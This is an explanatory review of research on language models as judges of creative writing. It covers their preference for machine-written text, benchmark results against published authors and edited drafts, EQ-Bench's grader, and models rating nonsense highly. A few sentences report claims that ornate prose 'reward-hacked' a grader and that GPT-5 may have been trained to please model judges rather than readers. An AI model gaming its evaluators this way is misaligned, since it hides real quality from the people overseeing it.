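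In one experiment, five models each described the same products, papers and films, then chose between each machine description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results to see whether models chose their own descriptions more often than expected, given each writer's appeal to all the models and each chooser's general leaning toward machine text. They did so by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so this extra preference may not exist. The shared preference for machine text was far larger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

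One of the five was Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model in the same series as the judge of the Reddit stories. The others were of similar age or older, and none of the texts was fiction, so the result may not apply to stories or to current models. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and notes that the question is relevant to its business. Still, the reanalysis shows that a judge can strongly prefer machine text with little or no self-preference.

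Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, so they could not check whether other models share the preference. They chose Llama 3.3 so that others could repeat the work, and they acknowledge that the best commercial models tend to agree with people slightly more. The choice of judge can matter a great deal on stories from this forum. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two human stories had received more upvotes. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where guessing would give 50%. *LitBench* did not test Llama 3.3 70B.

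### Agreement on individual stories

A judge could overrate machine stories as a group and still rank human ones well. To check this, Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the readers' on the 100 human stories alone, using Kendall's tau. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's ranking for surprise was essentially unrelated to the readers'. Effectiveness, novelty and usefulness also showed no significant agreement.

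Elaboration may be the easiest of the eleven to agree on because it depends on visible things such as length and detail. A crude statistic matched the readers' elaboration scores about as well as the judge did. The researchers replaced every word in a story with its part of speech and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink the result. Across all 200 stories, this ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with the readers' scores, which is only roughly comparable with the judge's figure because that used a different coefficient. Compression usually works better on longer texts, so both the judge's scores and the compression ratio may simply reflect story length. No other automatic measure in the study came closer to the readers' scores. The Creativity Index, which gives higher scores to wording that does not appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with their creativity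 scores.

The low agreement is partly due to the small number of ratings. With about two per story, a reader's mood or taste has a large effect on the average, which limits how closely any judge can match it. Tutone and colleagues do not report how well the readers agreed with one another, so the highest achievable agreement is unknown. The small number of ratings matters less for the comparison between groups, because random differences between readers tend to cancel out over 100 stories.

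The judge's high scores also limit how closely they can agree with readers' scores. Its average of 4.90 for the creativity of human stories means that at least nine in ten of those ratings were 5s, since any other rating is at least one point lower. Most of the stories were therefore tied for first place. These ties cannot fully explain the weaker agreement on surprise, because the judge's elaboration scores were even more crowded at the top and agreed with readers' scores far better. The judge seems to have had particular difficulty recognizing what readers found surprising.

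The usefulness scores have a simpler explanation. The definition covers whether the text is "consistent with the initial request," but the judge's prompt contained only the definition and the story, not the premise the writer had been given, so the judge had to infer the request. It gave both groups their lowest scores on usefulness, perhaps because the prompt recommended a 3 when the evidence was insufficient. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, the question about relevance included the writing prompt, and a model and the teachers agreed more on that question than on any other.

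The readers' creativity scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and had no relation to surprise. Tutone and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge treats creativity as something closer to surface detail. That fits their other results, but the evidence is thin because the judge gave a 5 for creativity to every machine story and most of the human ones. Its correlations therefore depend on the few human stories that scored lower.

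### Perplexity and the judge's scores

If a judge rewards text that is familiar to it, its scores should be lower for stories with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable wording. Across all 200 stories, perplexity correlated negatively with all eleven of the judge's scores. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty, and weaker but still negative for surprise and creativity.

The paper is unclear about which model supplied the perplexity figures. The results section describes it as the same model as the judge, which would be Llama 3.3 70B, but the methods section names Llama 3 8B, a much smaller base model. Tutone and colleagues interpret the correlation as a conflict between the judge's internal uncertainty and the scores it gives, which requires the figures to come from the judge itself. If they came from the smaller model, they show only that the judge gave lower scores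 to text that a related model predicted poorly.

Even with the right model, perplexity is a poor measure of surprise in a story. A misspelled name can raise it much more than a murder revealed in plain words does. The readers' scores also tended to fall slightly as perplexity rose, most clearly for effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21).

The larger problem is that the correlation pools human and machine stories, as the regression on the five-sentence stories did. The human stories usually have higher perplexity, and this judge scored them lower. That alone would produce a negative correlation between perplexity and score, even if the judge was responding to something else, such as grammar or tidy endings.

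An appendix to the paper therefore matters more than the main result, because it analyzes the groups separately. Among the machine stories, the negative correlation becomes very weakly positive. This is almost worthless as evidence that familiarity has no effect, because the judge gave nearly every machine story the same high scores, which would hide any preference among them. Six of the eleven scores were identical for every machine story, so the researchers had to leave them out, and four of the remaining five averaged 4.90 or more.

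Among the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, the correlation between those scores and perplexity stayed negative, so the difference between human and model stories cannot explain all of it. But perplexity also rises with spelling mistakes, garbled sentences and confusing plots, which even a judge with no preference for familiar text would mark down. The readers' scores for these stories also fell as perplexity rose, most of all for fluency and effectiveness, the qualities that careless writing would damage first.

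## Published authors and edited paragraphs: judges tested against professional writers

The human stories in the earlier experiments came mostly from amateurs, so judges that preferred the machine stories may have been right. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) gave the judges stronger human writing. Their Writing Quality benchmark includes paragraphs by authors such as Alice Munro and Joan Didion, as well as machine-written paragraphs edited by trained writers.

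### The five datasets

In each item, the judge reads two texts written for the same instruction and chooses the better one. The 4,729 items come from five datasets:

| Dataset | What each pair compares | Who chose the better text | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A published author's paragraph and a model's imitation | Nobody (the researchers assume it is the author's) | 1,120 |
| Style Mimic | A published author's paragraph and a student's imitation | Nobody (the researchers assume it is the author's) | 300 |
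| Art or Artifice | Two of four stories: one from the *New Yorker* and three by models from 2023 or earlier | Majority of three experts | 144 |
| LAMP-test | Two of three versions of a machine paragraph: the draft, a writer's edit and a model's edit | Majority of three professional writers | 1,206 |
| LM Arena | Two models' answers to a creative request | Users of a public website | 1,959 |

Synthetic Mirror starts from 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction. A model summarized each paragraph, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote a new paragraph from the summary in the author's style. In Style Mimic, students in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs wrote the imitations after studying 20 samples of the author's work.

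Every pair outside LM Arena appears twice, with the order of the texts swapped, so the 4,729 items cover 3,344 different pairs. A judge that always chose the first text would therefore score exactly 50% on these four datasets. Order effects can pull a score toward 50%, but they cannot explain a score far below it.

### The judges' scores

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested four language models without examples or special training, and tested GPT-4o again with five examples in the prompt. Three of the models (DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3) are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers also tested Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. They counted the text that Pangram rated as more human as its choice. These are the percentages of correct choices:

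| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | Style Mimic | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 39.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
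| Skywork | 90.3 | 34.0 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 65.0 |

The lowest score is GPT-4o's 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, which means it chose the machine paragraph 92.5% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell the paragraphs apart would score about 50%, so GPT-4o was clearly responding to a difference between them.

GPT-4o wrote half of those machine paragraphs, but a preference for its own writing cannot account for the result. Even if GPT-4o always chose its own paragraph over the author's, it must have chosen Claude's at least 85% of the time to reach 92.5% overall. DeepSeek-R1 wrote none of the paragraphs and still chose the machine version in 68.5% of cases.

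Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not do significantly better than models without reasoning. On average, o1 scored 11 points above GPT-4o and o3 scored 23 points above it, but these gains came mostly from the datasets that include published authors. On LAMP-test, where every text began as a machine draft, the three reasoning models scored between 39.2% and 41.4%, hardly better than GPT-4o's 37.8%.

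The five examples also helped GPT-4o much more on Synthetic Mirror, where they raised its score by 32 points, than on LAMP-test, where they raised it by only 2.5. One possible reason is that the examples and the extra reasoning helped the models identify which text came from a published author, without changing the qualities they favored in a paragraph.

Skywork is an exception to the preference for machine text. It chose the published author's text over the machine's in 90.3% of cases, although it also preferred the students' imitations to the published originals about two-thirds of the time. The reward models in *StoryAlign* did especially poorly when the better story was written by a human, so reward models evidently differ widely in how they judge human writing against machine writing.

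Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Art or Artifice has only 72 different pairs, all from 12 prompts, which gives a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. For Style Mimic, with 150 pairs, the margin is about 8 points. GPT-4o could have scored 56.2% on Art or Artifice and 47.7% on Style Mimic by guessing.

### Better by assumption

The benchmark's summary table lists experts as the annotators of Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, but no expert compared those pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed that the published author's paragraph was better. These two datasets make up 30% of the items but 40% of the average score, because the average weights each dataset equally.

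Without them, GPT-4o's average rises from 40.9% to 49.8%. On the same three datasets, where people chose the better text, DeepSeek-R1 averages 50.4%, o1 54.6% and o3 62.1%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 therefore do no better than guessing on these datasets. GPT-4o's average is well below chance only if one accepts the assumption about published authors.

Expert readers often prefer human writing to a model's, but not always. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 MFA writers and three models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from an ordinary prompt, expert judges preferred the human imitation in 82.7% of blind comparisons. After the researchers trained models on an author's complete works, the judges preferred the machine text in 62% of cases.

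The models in Synthetic Mirror also worked from ordinary prompts, so experts would probably prefer most of the published paragraphs there. If they chose the human text about 83% of the time, a judge with the same taste would score about 83%. Pangram's 100% therefore shows perfect detection, not perfect judgment of quality. GPT-4o's 7.5% would still be far from the experts' view. It might be closer to ordinary readers' view, since the 131 lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment consistently preferred the machine writing.

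The assumption is weaker for Style Mimic. A good student may sometimes write a better paragraph than a famous author, and nobody checked how often this happened. The originals are also published, so a judge may have seen them in training and could choose the right paragraph because it recognizes the passage.

### A paragraph by Annie Ernaux

Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate the judges' preferences with a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. The narrator remembers dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours. Someone compares the food to "pig slop," and the paragraph describes anger at being "treated with contempt because we were not chic customers."

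The machine version keeps the restaurant, the mirrors and the slight, and adds an explanation of what the evening meant. Its narrator realizes that the evening was "not just a meal but the precise moment when social class became visible." She sees class in a pot of yogurt and in the waitress's averted eyes. The quoted sentence has two of the habits described earlier, the "not X but Y" construction and the stated theme.

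The language model judge compared Ernaux's paragraph with its own and chose its own. Its explanation cited the narrator's "evolving realization" and phrases that add "nuance and emotional weight" as strengths of the machine paragraph. It labeled Ernaux's descriptions "literal" and listed "less of a clear emotional journey" as a weakness of her paragraph.

In giving these reasons, the judge rewards a paragraph for stating its meaning. Ernaux also names the contempt and the reason for it, but she does so to explain why people were angry that evening, while the machine's narrator explains what the evening taught her about society. Ernaux is known for deliberately flat prose, which the judge treated as a lack of skill. Its reasons do not address whether a plain account of a humiliation might be more effective than a commentary on it.

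The researchers chose this single example because it shows the problem clearly. They give the result for only one order of the two texts, so the order may have influenced the judge's choice. The judge's stated reasons may also differ from what produced that choice. Ernaux writes in French, so the judge was also assessing a translator's English.

### Edited drafts as a controlled test

A machine's imitation of Ernaux differs from the original in many ways at once, including detail, length and sentence rhythm. An edited draft differs much less from the unedited one, so the LAMP-test pairs are the closest the benchmark comes to a controlled experiment.

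These pairs come from the LAMP corpus ("Language model Authored, Manually Polished"). Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu created it for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) by hiring writers to improve machine prose. They first turned about a thousand published paragraphs, mostly *New Yorker* fiction, into writing instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the instructions, writing paragraphs that averaged 205 words. The researchers had already instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to rely on "nuance, simplicity, and subtext."

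Eight writers with MFA training first edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers grouped those descriptions into seven categories. Then 18 writers, most with MFA degrees and the rest still studying for one, edited all 1,057 paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph:

| Category | Typical problem | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Misused words, unclear pronouns, "seemed to" before a verb | 28% |
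| Poor sentence structure | Run-on or convoluted sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | Stating what the reader can already infer | 18% |
| Cliché | Overused phrases and comparisons | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense | Excess metaphors and adjectives, vague generalities, accidental shifts of tense | 17% together |

Three of the writers edited the same draft, which contained the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle." One shortened it to "The numbers stared back." Another called it a cliché and rewrote it with the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height." The third deleted it as unnecessary exposition. All three thought the phrase was a problem but fixed it differently, and the second writer's version is hardly plainer than the original.

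Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits kept the meaning of the original by an automatic measure of similarity, although the researchers admit that their cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Some of the other edits added new facts. For example, one writer replaced a phrase about "unsaid words" between characters with the fact that one of them had not told the others her boyfriend was black.

The labels in LAMP-test come from readers, unlike those in Synthetic Mirror. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of about 200 paragraphs: the machine draft, a writer's edit, and an edit by the model that had written the draft. They did not know which version was which, and none of them ranked a paragraph they had seen before. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the machine draft last 60% of the time. Another version beat the writer's edit in the other 35% of rankings, so assuming that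 the edited text is better would have produced many wrong labels.

Agreement among the writers was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their preferences were consistent enough for a model to learn. A small model trained on other LAMP edits chose the majority's favorite in 76.1% of the test items. The ready-made language models chose it in only 37.8% to 41.4%, so they preferred the version the writers liked less about three times in five. The drafts and edits share most of their wording and content, so a general preference for machine plots or subjects cannot explain this result.

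This is stronger evidence for a preference for machine-like prose than the results on whole stories, but it does not separate ornament from other flaws in the drafts. Nearly half of the edits fixed awkward wording or sentence structure, not clichés or purple prose. Substantial cuts were also more common than substantial additions (18% against 8%), so the edited versions were probably shorter on average, and a judge that favored longer texts would tend to choose the drafts.

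The benchmark also reports a single score for all three kinds of LAMP pair. Each paragraph has three versions, so two-thirds of the pairs should include a writer's edit, though the benchmark paper gives the figure as one-third. Separate scores would show whether the judges rejected the writers' edits, the models' edits or both.

The readers' experience may also have affected their rankings. All twelve had helped to edit the corpus, so they had spent many hours removing the same faults from machine paragraphs. Phrases such as "a sense of" recur throughout the drafts, and the word "unspoken" appears in about 15% of them. Like the experts who read all the five-sentence stories, these writers may have grown tired of the repetition. They also had similar training, and writers from other backgrounds might have ranked the versions differently.

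The judges' choices are more surprising because models of the same generation could find and fix some of these problems when asked. Given five examples of writers' edits, GPT-4o marked problem passages that overlapped with a writer's at a rate of 0.46, compared with 0.57 between two writers. Writers change a large part of each paragraph, so even random marks would overlap somewhat. But when the models rewrote the passages they had marked, the twelve writers generally preferred the result to the original draft.

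A model could often improve a paragraph by the writers' standards, yet GPT-4o tended to prefer the unedited version when asked which was better. A failure to notice clichés doesn't fully explain this preference. Models seem to apply a different standard when told to look for particular faults than when asked an open question about quality.

### Newer judges

The language models in the results table date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. No scores on the full benchmark appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models on the LM Arena part. Without further training, Qwen3-4B scored 55.5% and Gemma 3 12B scored 59.6%, while six existing reward models scored between 52.8% and 59.2%. These scores are in the same range as those of GPT-4o and o3, but LM Arena contains no human writing, so they do not show whether newer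 judges still prefer machine text to human text.

A current model could score well on Synthetic Mirror without having better taste. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the leading models now detect AI text about as well as specialized detectors, including a recent version of Pangram. Claude Fable 5.2 can also name the human author of some texts, though it still has difficulty identifying less-known writers. A judge that recognized Munro, or recognized the imitation as machine-written, could choose the published paragraph for that reason alone.

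That shortcut would be less useful on LAMP-test, where all three versions began as machine drafts. Pangram scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror but only 56.5% on the edited paragraphs. Testing newer judges on those paragraphs would better indicate whether their preferences have changed.

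## Ornate prose: an overloaded story and sentences that mean nothing

Two cases give more direct evidence about the effect of ornament than the LAMP results, which do not isolate it. In one, an automatic grader chose a metaphor-heavy story that professional writers had rejected. In the other, models rated nearly meaningless sentences high in literary quality.

### How EQ-Bench grades stories

The grader belongs to EQ-Bench, a set of public benchmarks by Sam Paech, the first author of *Antislop*. For the creative writing leaderboard, each model writes three stories for each of 32 prompts. The prompts target known weak spots of language models, such as humor, romance and spatial awareness, according to *Exploring the Art of AI*, Wombatech's summary of the benchmark. A judge model scores each story alone against a rubric and also compares it with another model's story for the same prompt. The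 comparisons give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, where beating a stronger opponent earns more points.

In each comparison, the judge names the better writer on each of nine criteria and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. Wider margins move the ratings further. Two of the criteria are meant to penalize ornament. One covers flowery wordiness and showy vocabulary, and the other covers needless metaphor and "poetic overload." The coherence criterion also covers metaphors, along with plot and characters' choices.

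According to EQ-Bench's documentation, which Wombatech quotes, the benchmark swaps the order of the two stories and cuts long ones short to reduce the effects of position and length, but it does not correct for a judge's preference for its own writing. The documentation also warns users that the judge probably has other biases of style and content that differ from their own tastes, and advises them to read the sample stories. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, a page about an older test of the judges themselves, lists evaluating writing quality among the tasks that language models typically struggle with.

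EQ-Bench (2025) published a record from an older version of the benchmark in which the judge assesses a scene by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the scene, a famous actor meets a small-town bookstore owner, who bites her lip, fights a smile and is left with "the lingering scent of expensive cologne." The judge begins its analysis by calling the scene "compelling."

### Two stories about leaving for college

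The criticism comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback and training data to AI developers and so benefits if they distrust automatic graders. It runs a rival leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, whose judges are screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers who work through the company's platform. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, each between two models' responses to the same request.

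Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* prints in full two answers to a user's request for a "short story about transitioning from hs to college" in the style of Rita Mae Brown, the American author of *Rubyfruit Jungle*. One is by Kimi K2 Instruct, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time. In its first five sentences, time is a hound circling a tree, a hinge swings shut, roses have faded to "the color of old guilt," a mother wrings a dish towel "like it owed her money," and college is a kind of amnesia that people catch from library books. The narrator leaves home, begins an affair with her roommate and goes back for Thanksgiving. The story then jumps ahead to a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife, and the narrator closes with advice for the young.

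The other story, by Gemini 3 Flash, is plainer. Its narrator arrives with monogrammed towels, meets a roommate whose cat is called Houdini, and learns to speak up in seminars. Most of its figures of speech are jokes with an obvious point, such as the line that a graduation ceremony "felt like a polite eviction."

Several of the company's writers read both stories, and all preferred Gemini's. One said that the Kimi story was full of "nonsensical" literary devices, "excessive to the point of parody," and that its last paragraph mixed so many earlier metaphors that it "sounds like gibberish." The same writer objected that the story ends years after college, although the user had asked for one about the transition.

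Some of the metaphors do make little sense on a close reading. A hound with its nose to a tree has its tail toward the rest of the woods, which doesn't clearly amount to "tail to the past." At the end, the reader is told to listen not for the click of the hinge but for an engine, tires on gravel and the hound, which now runs "ahead of its own echo." Each image comes from earlier in the story or fits its setting, but together they don't form a picture of anything. Other lines are easy to understand. The mother's letters come in envelopes "thin as repentance," and she never asks about her daughter's grades or heart. The writer is complaining both that some metaphors don't make sense and that there are too many of them.

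EQ-Bench's grader disagreed with the writers:

| Criterion | Story favored | Margin (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Character authenticity and insight | Kimi K2 | 5 |
| Interesting and original | Kimi K2 | 4 |
| Writing quality | Kimi K2 | 4 |
| Coherence | Kimi K2 | 3 |
| Instruction following | Kimi K2 | 4 |
| World and atmosphere | Kimi K2 | 4 |
| Avoids clichés | Kimi K2 | 4 |
| Avoids verbosity | Gemini 3 Flash | 1 |
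| Avoids poetic overload | Gemini 3 Flash | 2 |

The margins add up to 28 for Kimi's story and 3 for Gemini's. The grader found the excess when a criterion explicitly covered it, much as GPT-4o could mark weak passages in the LAMP drafts when the researchers asked it to. But the grader treated the excess as a small flaw in a better story. The writer thought the metaphors spoiled almost everything else because they made the story hard to follow.

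Coherence is the clearest disagreement, since that criterion explicitly includes metaphor. The verdict on clichés is easier to defend, because the criterion concerns characters, dialogue and plot, and a new metaphor is not a cliché even if it makes no sense. A reasonable reader might also agree with the grader on character and atmosphere, since Kimi's story has scenes, dialogue and several distinct people, while Gemini's is mostly summary. The verdict on instructions is debatable, because most of the story takes place between August and December of the first year, although the ending jumps ahead by years.

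Length may also have influenced the grader. Kimi's story is about 880 words and Gemini's about 500. EQ-Bench truncates long stories, which would reduce that difference but could also have removed the ending that troubled the writer most. Surge AI doesn't report whether the grader saw complete stories or whether it compared them in both orders.

Language models wrote both stories, so a preference for machine text cannot explain the grader's choice. The writers objected to the metaphors, not to machine-like prose as a whole. They accepted the ending of Gemini's story, where the narrator realizes that she was "transitioning not from one school to another" but toward a new version of herself, even though it combines the "not X but Y" pattern with a stated theme.

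### How often the grader and the writers disagree

Surge AI chose this example to make its case, and a single example shows that a grader can fail badly on ornate prose, but not how often it does. More broadly, the company reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time," which, taken at face value, is slightly worse than guessing.

The figure is hard to interpret, however. "As little as" implies that 43% is the lowest of several results, which would make it weaker evidence, and the company publishes neither the other results nor the number of comparisons behind this one. With fewer than about 200 comparisons, 43% would not differ significantly from chance. The company also claims that many leading AI labs have noticed a negative correlation between EQ-Bench scores and good creative writing, but it doesn't name the labs or give their data.

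Surge AI describes EQ-Bench's grader as based on Claude 3.7, while Wombatech names Claude Sonnet 4, so the benchmark may have changed judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did comparatively well in Fein and colleagues' test on Reddit stories, but a judge that can predict which amateur stories are popular may still misjudge a model's overwritten ones.

A later version of the company's leaderboard suggests that the writers' low opinion of Kimi K2 was not limited to one story. Surge AI ranks it 33rd of 35 models, with a rating of 885, while Gemini 3 Flash has 1,053. If these ratings follow the usual Elo formula, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is

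share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. A difference of 168 gives 0.72, so the writers would still prefer Kimi K2's response in more than a quarter of its comparisons with Gemini 3 Flash. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has a rating of 1,066 and shares fourth place. Whatever the writers disliked in the 2025 model, its successors have either less of it or strengths that make up for it.

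### Ornament that fits and detail that does not

Surge AI's other examples help separate ornament from related qualities such as sentimentality. In one, a parent wanted a short speech to thank school staff who had given the family gift cards while their child was in the hospital. Kimi K2 wrote of steam that would fog the listeners' glasses "the way your compassion blurred our fear." A writer found the speech far too poetic for someone dropping off coffee, but added that such metaphors might suit an award ceremony. The winning speech, by GPT-5.2 Chat, was also sentimental but far less figurative.

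Ornament did not always count against a story. One prompt asked for a horror comedy about someone who slowly realizes that their whole life is a setup for a television show by the British illusionist Derren Brown. Kimi 2.5's story, which includes milk that "expired yesterday but tasted like tomorrow" and ends with milk that "tastes like applause," beat a much plainer one by Amazon's Nova 2 Pro. The writer who judged the pair was confused at first and then impressed. The strange comparisons suit a narrator who no longer trusts ordinary things. Surge AI quotes the writer's comment differently on its leaderboard than elsewhere, with one version calling the writing "quite creative" and the other "brilliant," so the company's quotations may not be exact.

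In another example, the grader preferred a text with almost no ornament. A distraught mother asked for a text message telling her partner that she was leaving him. Nova 2 Pro wrote a formal letter with headings and a numbered list whose first item was "Incompetence and Lack of Initiative." The writer preferred four short paragraphs by GPT-5.2 Chat. Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's grader favored Nova on originality, writing quality and atmosphere, and praised the letter's "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure." The grader called the format less realistic but more interesting.

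The letter is more than twice as long as the message the writer preferred, and Kimi's college story is also much longer than Gemini's. The grader may therefore be rewarding visible effort of any kind, including metaphor. The company's explanation, that the volume of literary devices "reward-hacked" the grader, is still a guess. Testing it would require removing metaphors from Kimi's story, changing nothing else, and running the grader again.

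### Rating sentences that mean almost nothing

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich, ran an experiment of that kind in the opposite direction. He started with a plain text and made its wording stranger. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a news agency report from March 2026, describes how he asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. This was the plain version:

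> The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera.

Heilig then altered the text with words from categories such as the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends "Photons whispering prayers."

*Götterdämmerung* is Wagner's opera about the downfall of the gods. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file to check whether anyone has altered it, so nothing can bleed through a hash. In the middle of the text, an "eschaton," a theological term for the end of the world, is "pooling" in a void. The man, the street and the rain are gone, leaving a string of words from opera, medicine, computing and theology in roughly grammatical order.

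GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.4 consistently rated such nonsense above the plainer versions, even with their reasoning features turned on. The Star gives neither average scores nor the number of trials, so its account shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Length is an unlikely explanation here. The plain text has 14 words and this nonsense version has 17, a much smaller difference than in the college stories or the five-sentence stories.

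The models were right to give the plain text a low mark, since three flat statements about a man in the rain have little literary merit. A model asked to rate literary quality may also assume that strange wording is deliberate, as it would be in an experimental poem. That could excuse a cautious middling score but not a high one, because the strange text has nothing to admire except its vocabulary.

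The most extreme versions use rarer words than the plain text, and their sentences no longer make sense. Two more sets of texts would separate the effects of these changes. One would use the rare words in sentences with a clear meaning, and the other would use plain words in nonsensical sentences, such as "The rain walked down the camera." If texts with rare words scored well whether or not they made sense, and the plain nonsense did not, the models would be rewarding vocabulary regardless of meaning. If the plain nonsense also scored well, the models might be scoring any nonsensical sentence as if it were a daring metaphor.

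Skill at interpreting text might even make the problem worse. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) had language models invent contexts for artificially generated sentences that had no original context. A judge that can invent a context for almost any sentence could mistake a meaningless sentence for a difficult one, and extra reasoning would give it more time to do so. This is only a possible explanation for why reasoning did not help Heilig's models, but it would fit the results on the LAMP drafts, where reasoning models barely outperformed GPT-4o.

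### Nonsense in arguments and in GPT-5's own fiction

Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate it. According to The Star, the nonsense could raise or lower the rating. A lower rating may be reasonable, because gibberish makes an argument less clear, but a higher one is harder to defend, because the nonsense adds no reason to accept the conclusion. The result suggests that literary-sounding language can affect ratings of writing that isn't literary, though it doesn't always raise them.

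Heilig's interest in the subject dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. He argued that the model's fiction sounded literary but often made no sense, and that Claude models nevertheless praised it as literature. If he is right, models from more than one company share a preference for such prose. He suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to write fiction that other models, rather than human readers, would rate highly. Claude's praise fits that suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and could have acquired the same preference separately.

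After he published details of a similar experiment that month, Heilig noticed that GPT sometimes called his test phrases a "literary experiment." He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them. The phrases may instead have entered the training data once they were online, or the model may have described them that way without having seen them, since "literary experiment" is a fair description. A model that recognizes a test phrase may rate it differently from new nonsense of the same kind, so later tests need fresh examples.

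Heilig's results stop at GPT-5.4, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of the GPT-6 models.

### Why nonsense is a problem for the familiarity explanation

Judges don't simply reward text they find familiar. If they did, Heilig's nonsense should have scored badly, because its wording is hard to predict. Readers have little reason to expect "corpus" after "Goetterdaemmerung's" or "pooling" after "eschaton," whereas "It was raining" is very predictable.

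Nobody appears to have published perplexities for Heilig's texts, and the difference in perplexity between the plain text and the nonsense could be smaller than it looks. "Cryptographic hash" and "existential void" are common phrases, so the second word of each is easy to predict. A model that often writes in this style may also assign higher probabilities to odd combinations after a few words in the same style. Researchers could check this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because they could read the probability of each word directly. They would first have to confirm that the model also rates nonsense highly, as the GPT models do.

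Even an accurate perplexity figure might not predict the rating. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), citing earlier work, notes that a base model's probabilities can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although such models seem unable to make the same judgment when asked. A score out of 10 is also an explicit judgment, and post-training affects how a model responds when asked for one. The judge could assign a text very low probability and still have learned to rate such text highly.

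In that case, a judge would be responding to a familiar style instead of familiar wording. Mythology, wounds, technical terms and neon light all occur in ambitious fiction, and a model could associate them with quality even in combinations it has never seen. Heilig's experiment fits this hypothesis better than the hypothesis that judges prefer low perplexity.

### Taking ornament away from good prose

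*What is Good?* (2026) tested whether rare words and other literary features raise a text's score. It removed them from literary prose, including work by Virginia Woolf and George Orwell, and had a DeepSeek model score the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only a little, while damaging the structure lowered them far more. The effects also varied by author, with Woolf's scores depending on her distinctive voice, unlike Orwell's. Removing all the features at once lowered the scores by 5.6 points, less than the sum of the separate losses, probably because the scores could not fall much further.

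The small effect of vocabulary seems to contradict Heilig's results, but the two experiments altered different kinds of text. A passage by Woolf in simpler words keeps its structure and much of its voice, which the judge can still reward. Heilig's plain text has almost nothing to reward until he adds the ornament. *What is Good?* acknowledges that the model may also have recognized some passages as the work of a famous author despite the simpler words, which would have kept their scores high. The experiments also used different models, and vocabulary may affect DeepSeek's scores less than GPT-5's.

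### Whether people have the same weakness

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, told the news agency that this kind of nonsense could cause an AI's "rational judgment" to be "short circuited," but that he was not sure people were very different. He said almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots, so we should expect language models to have them too.

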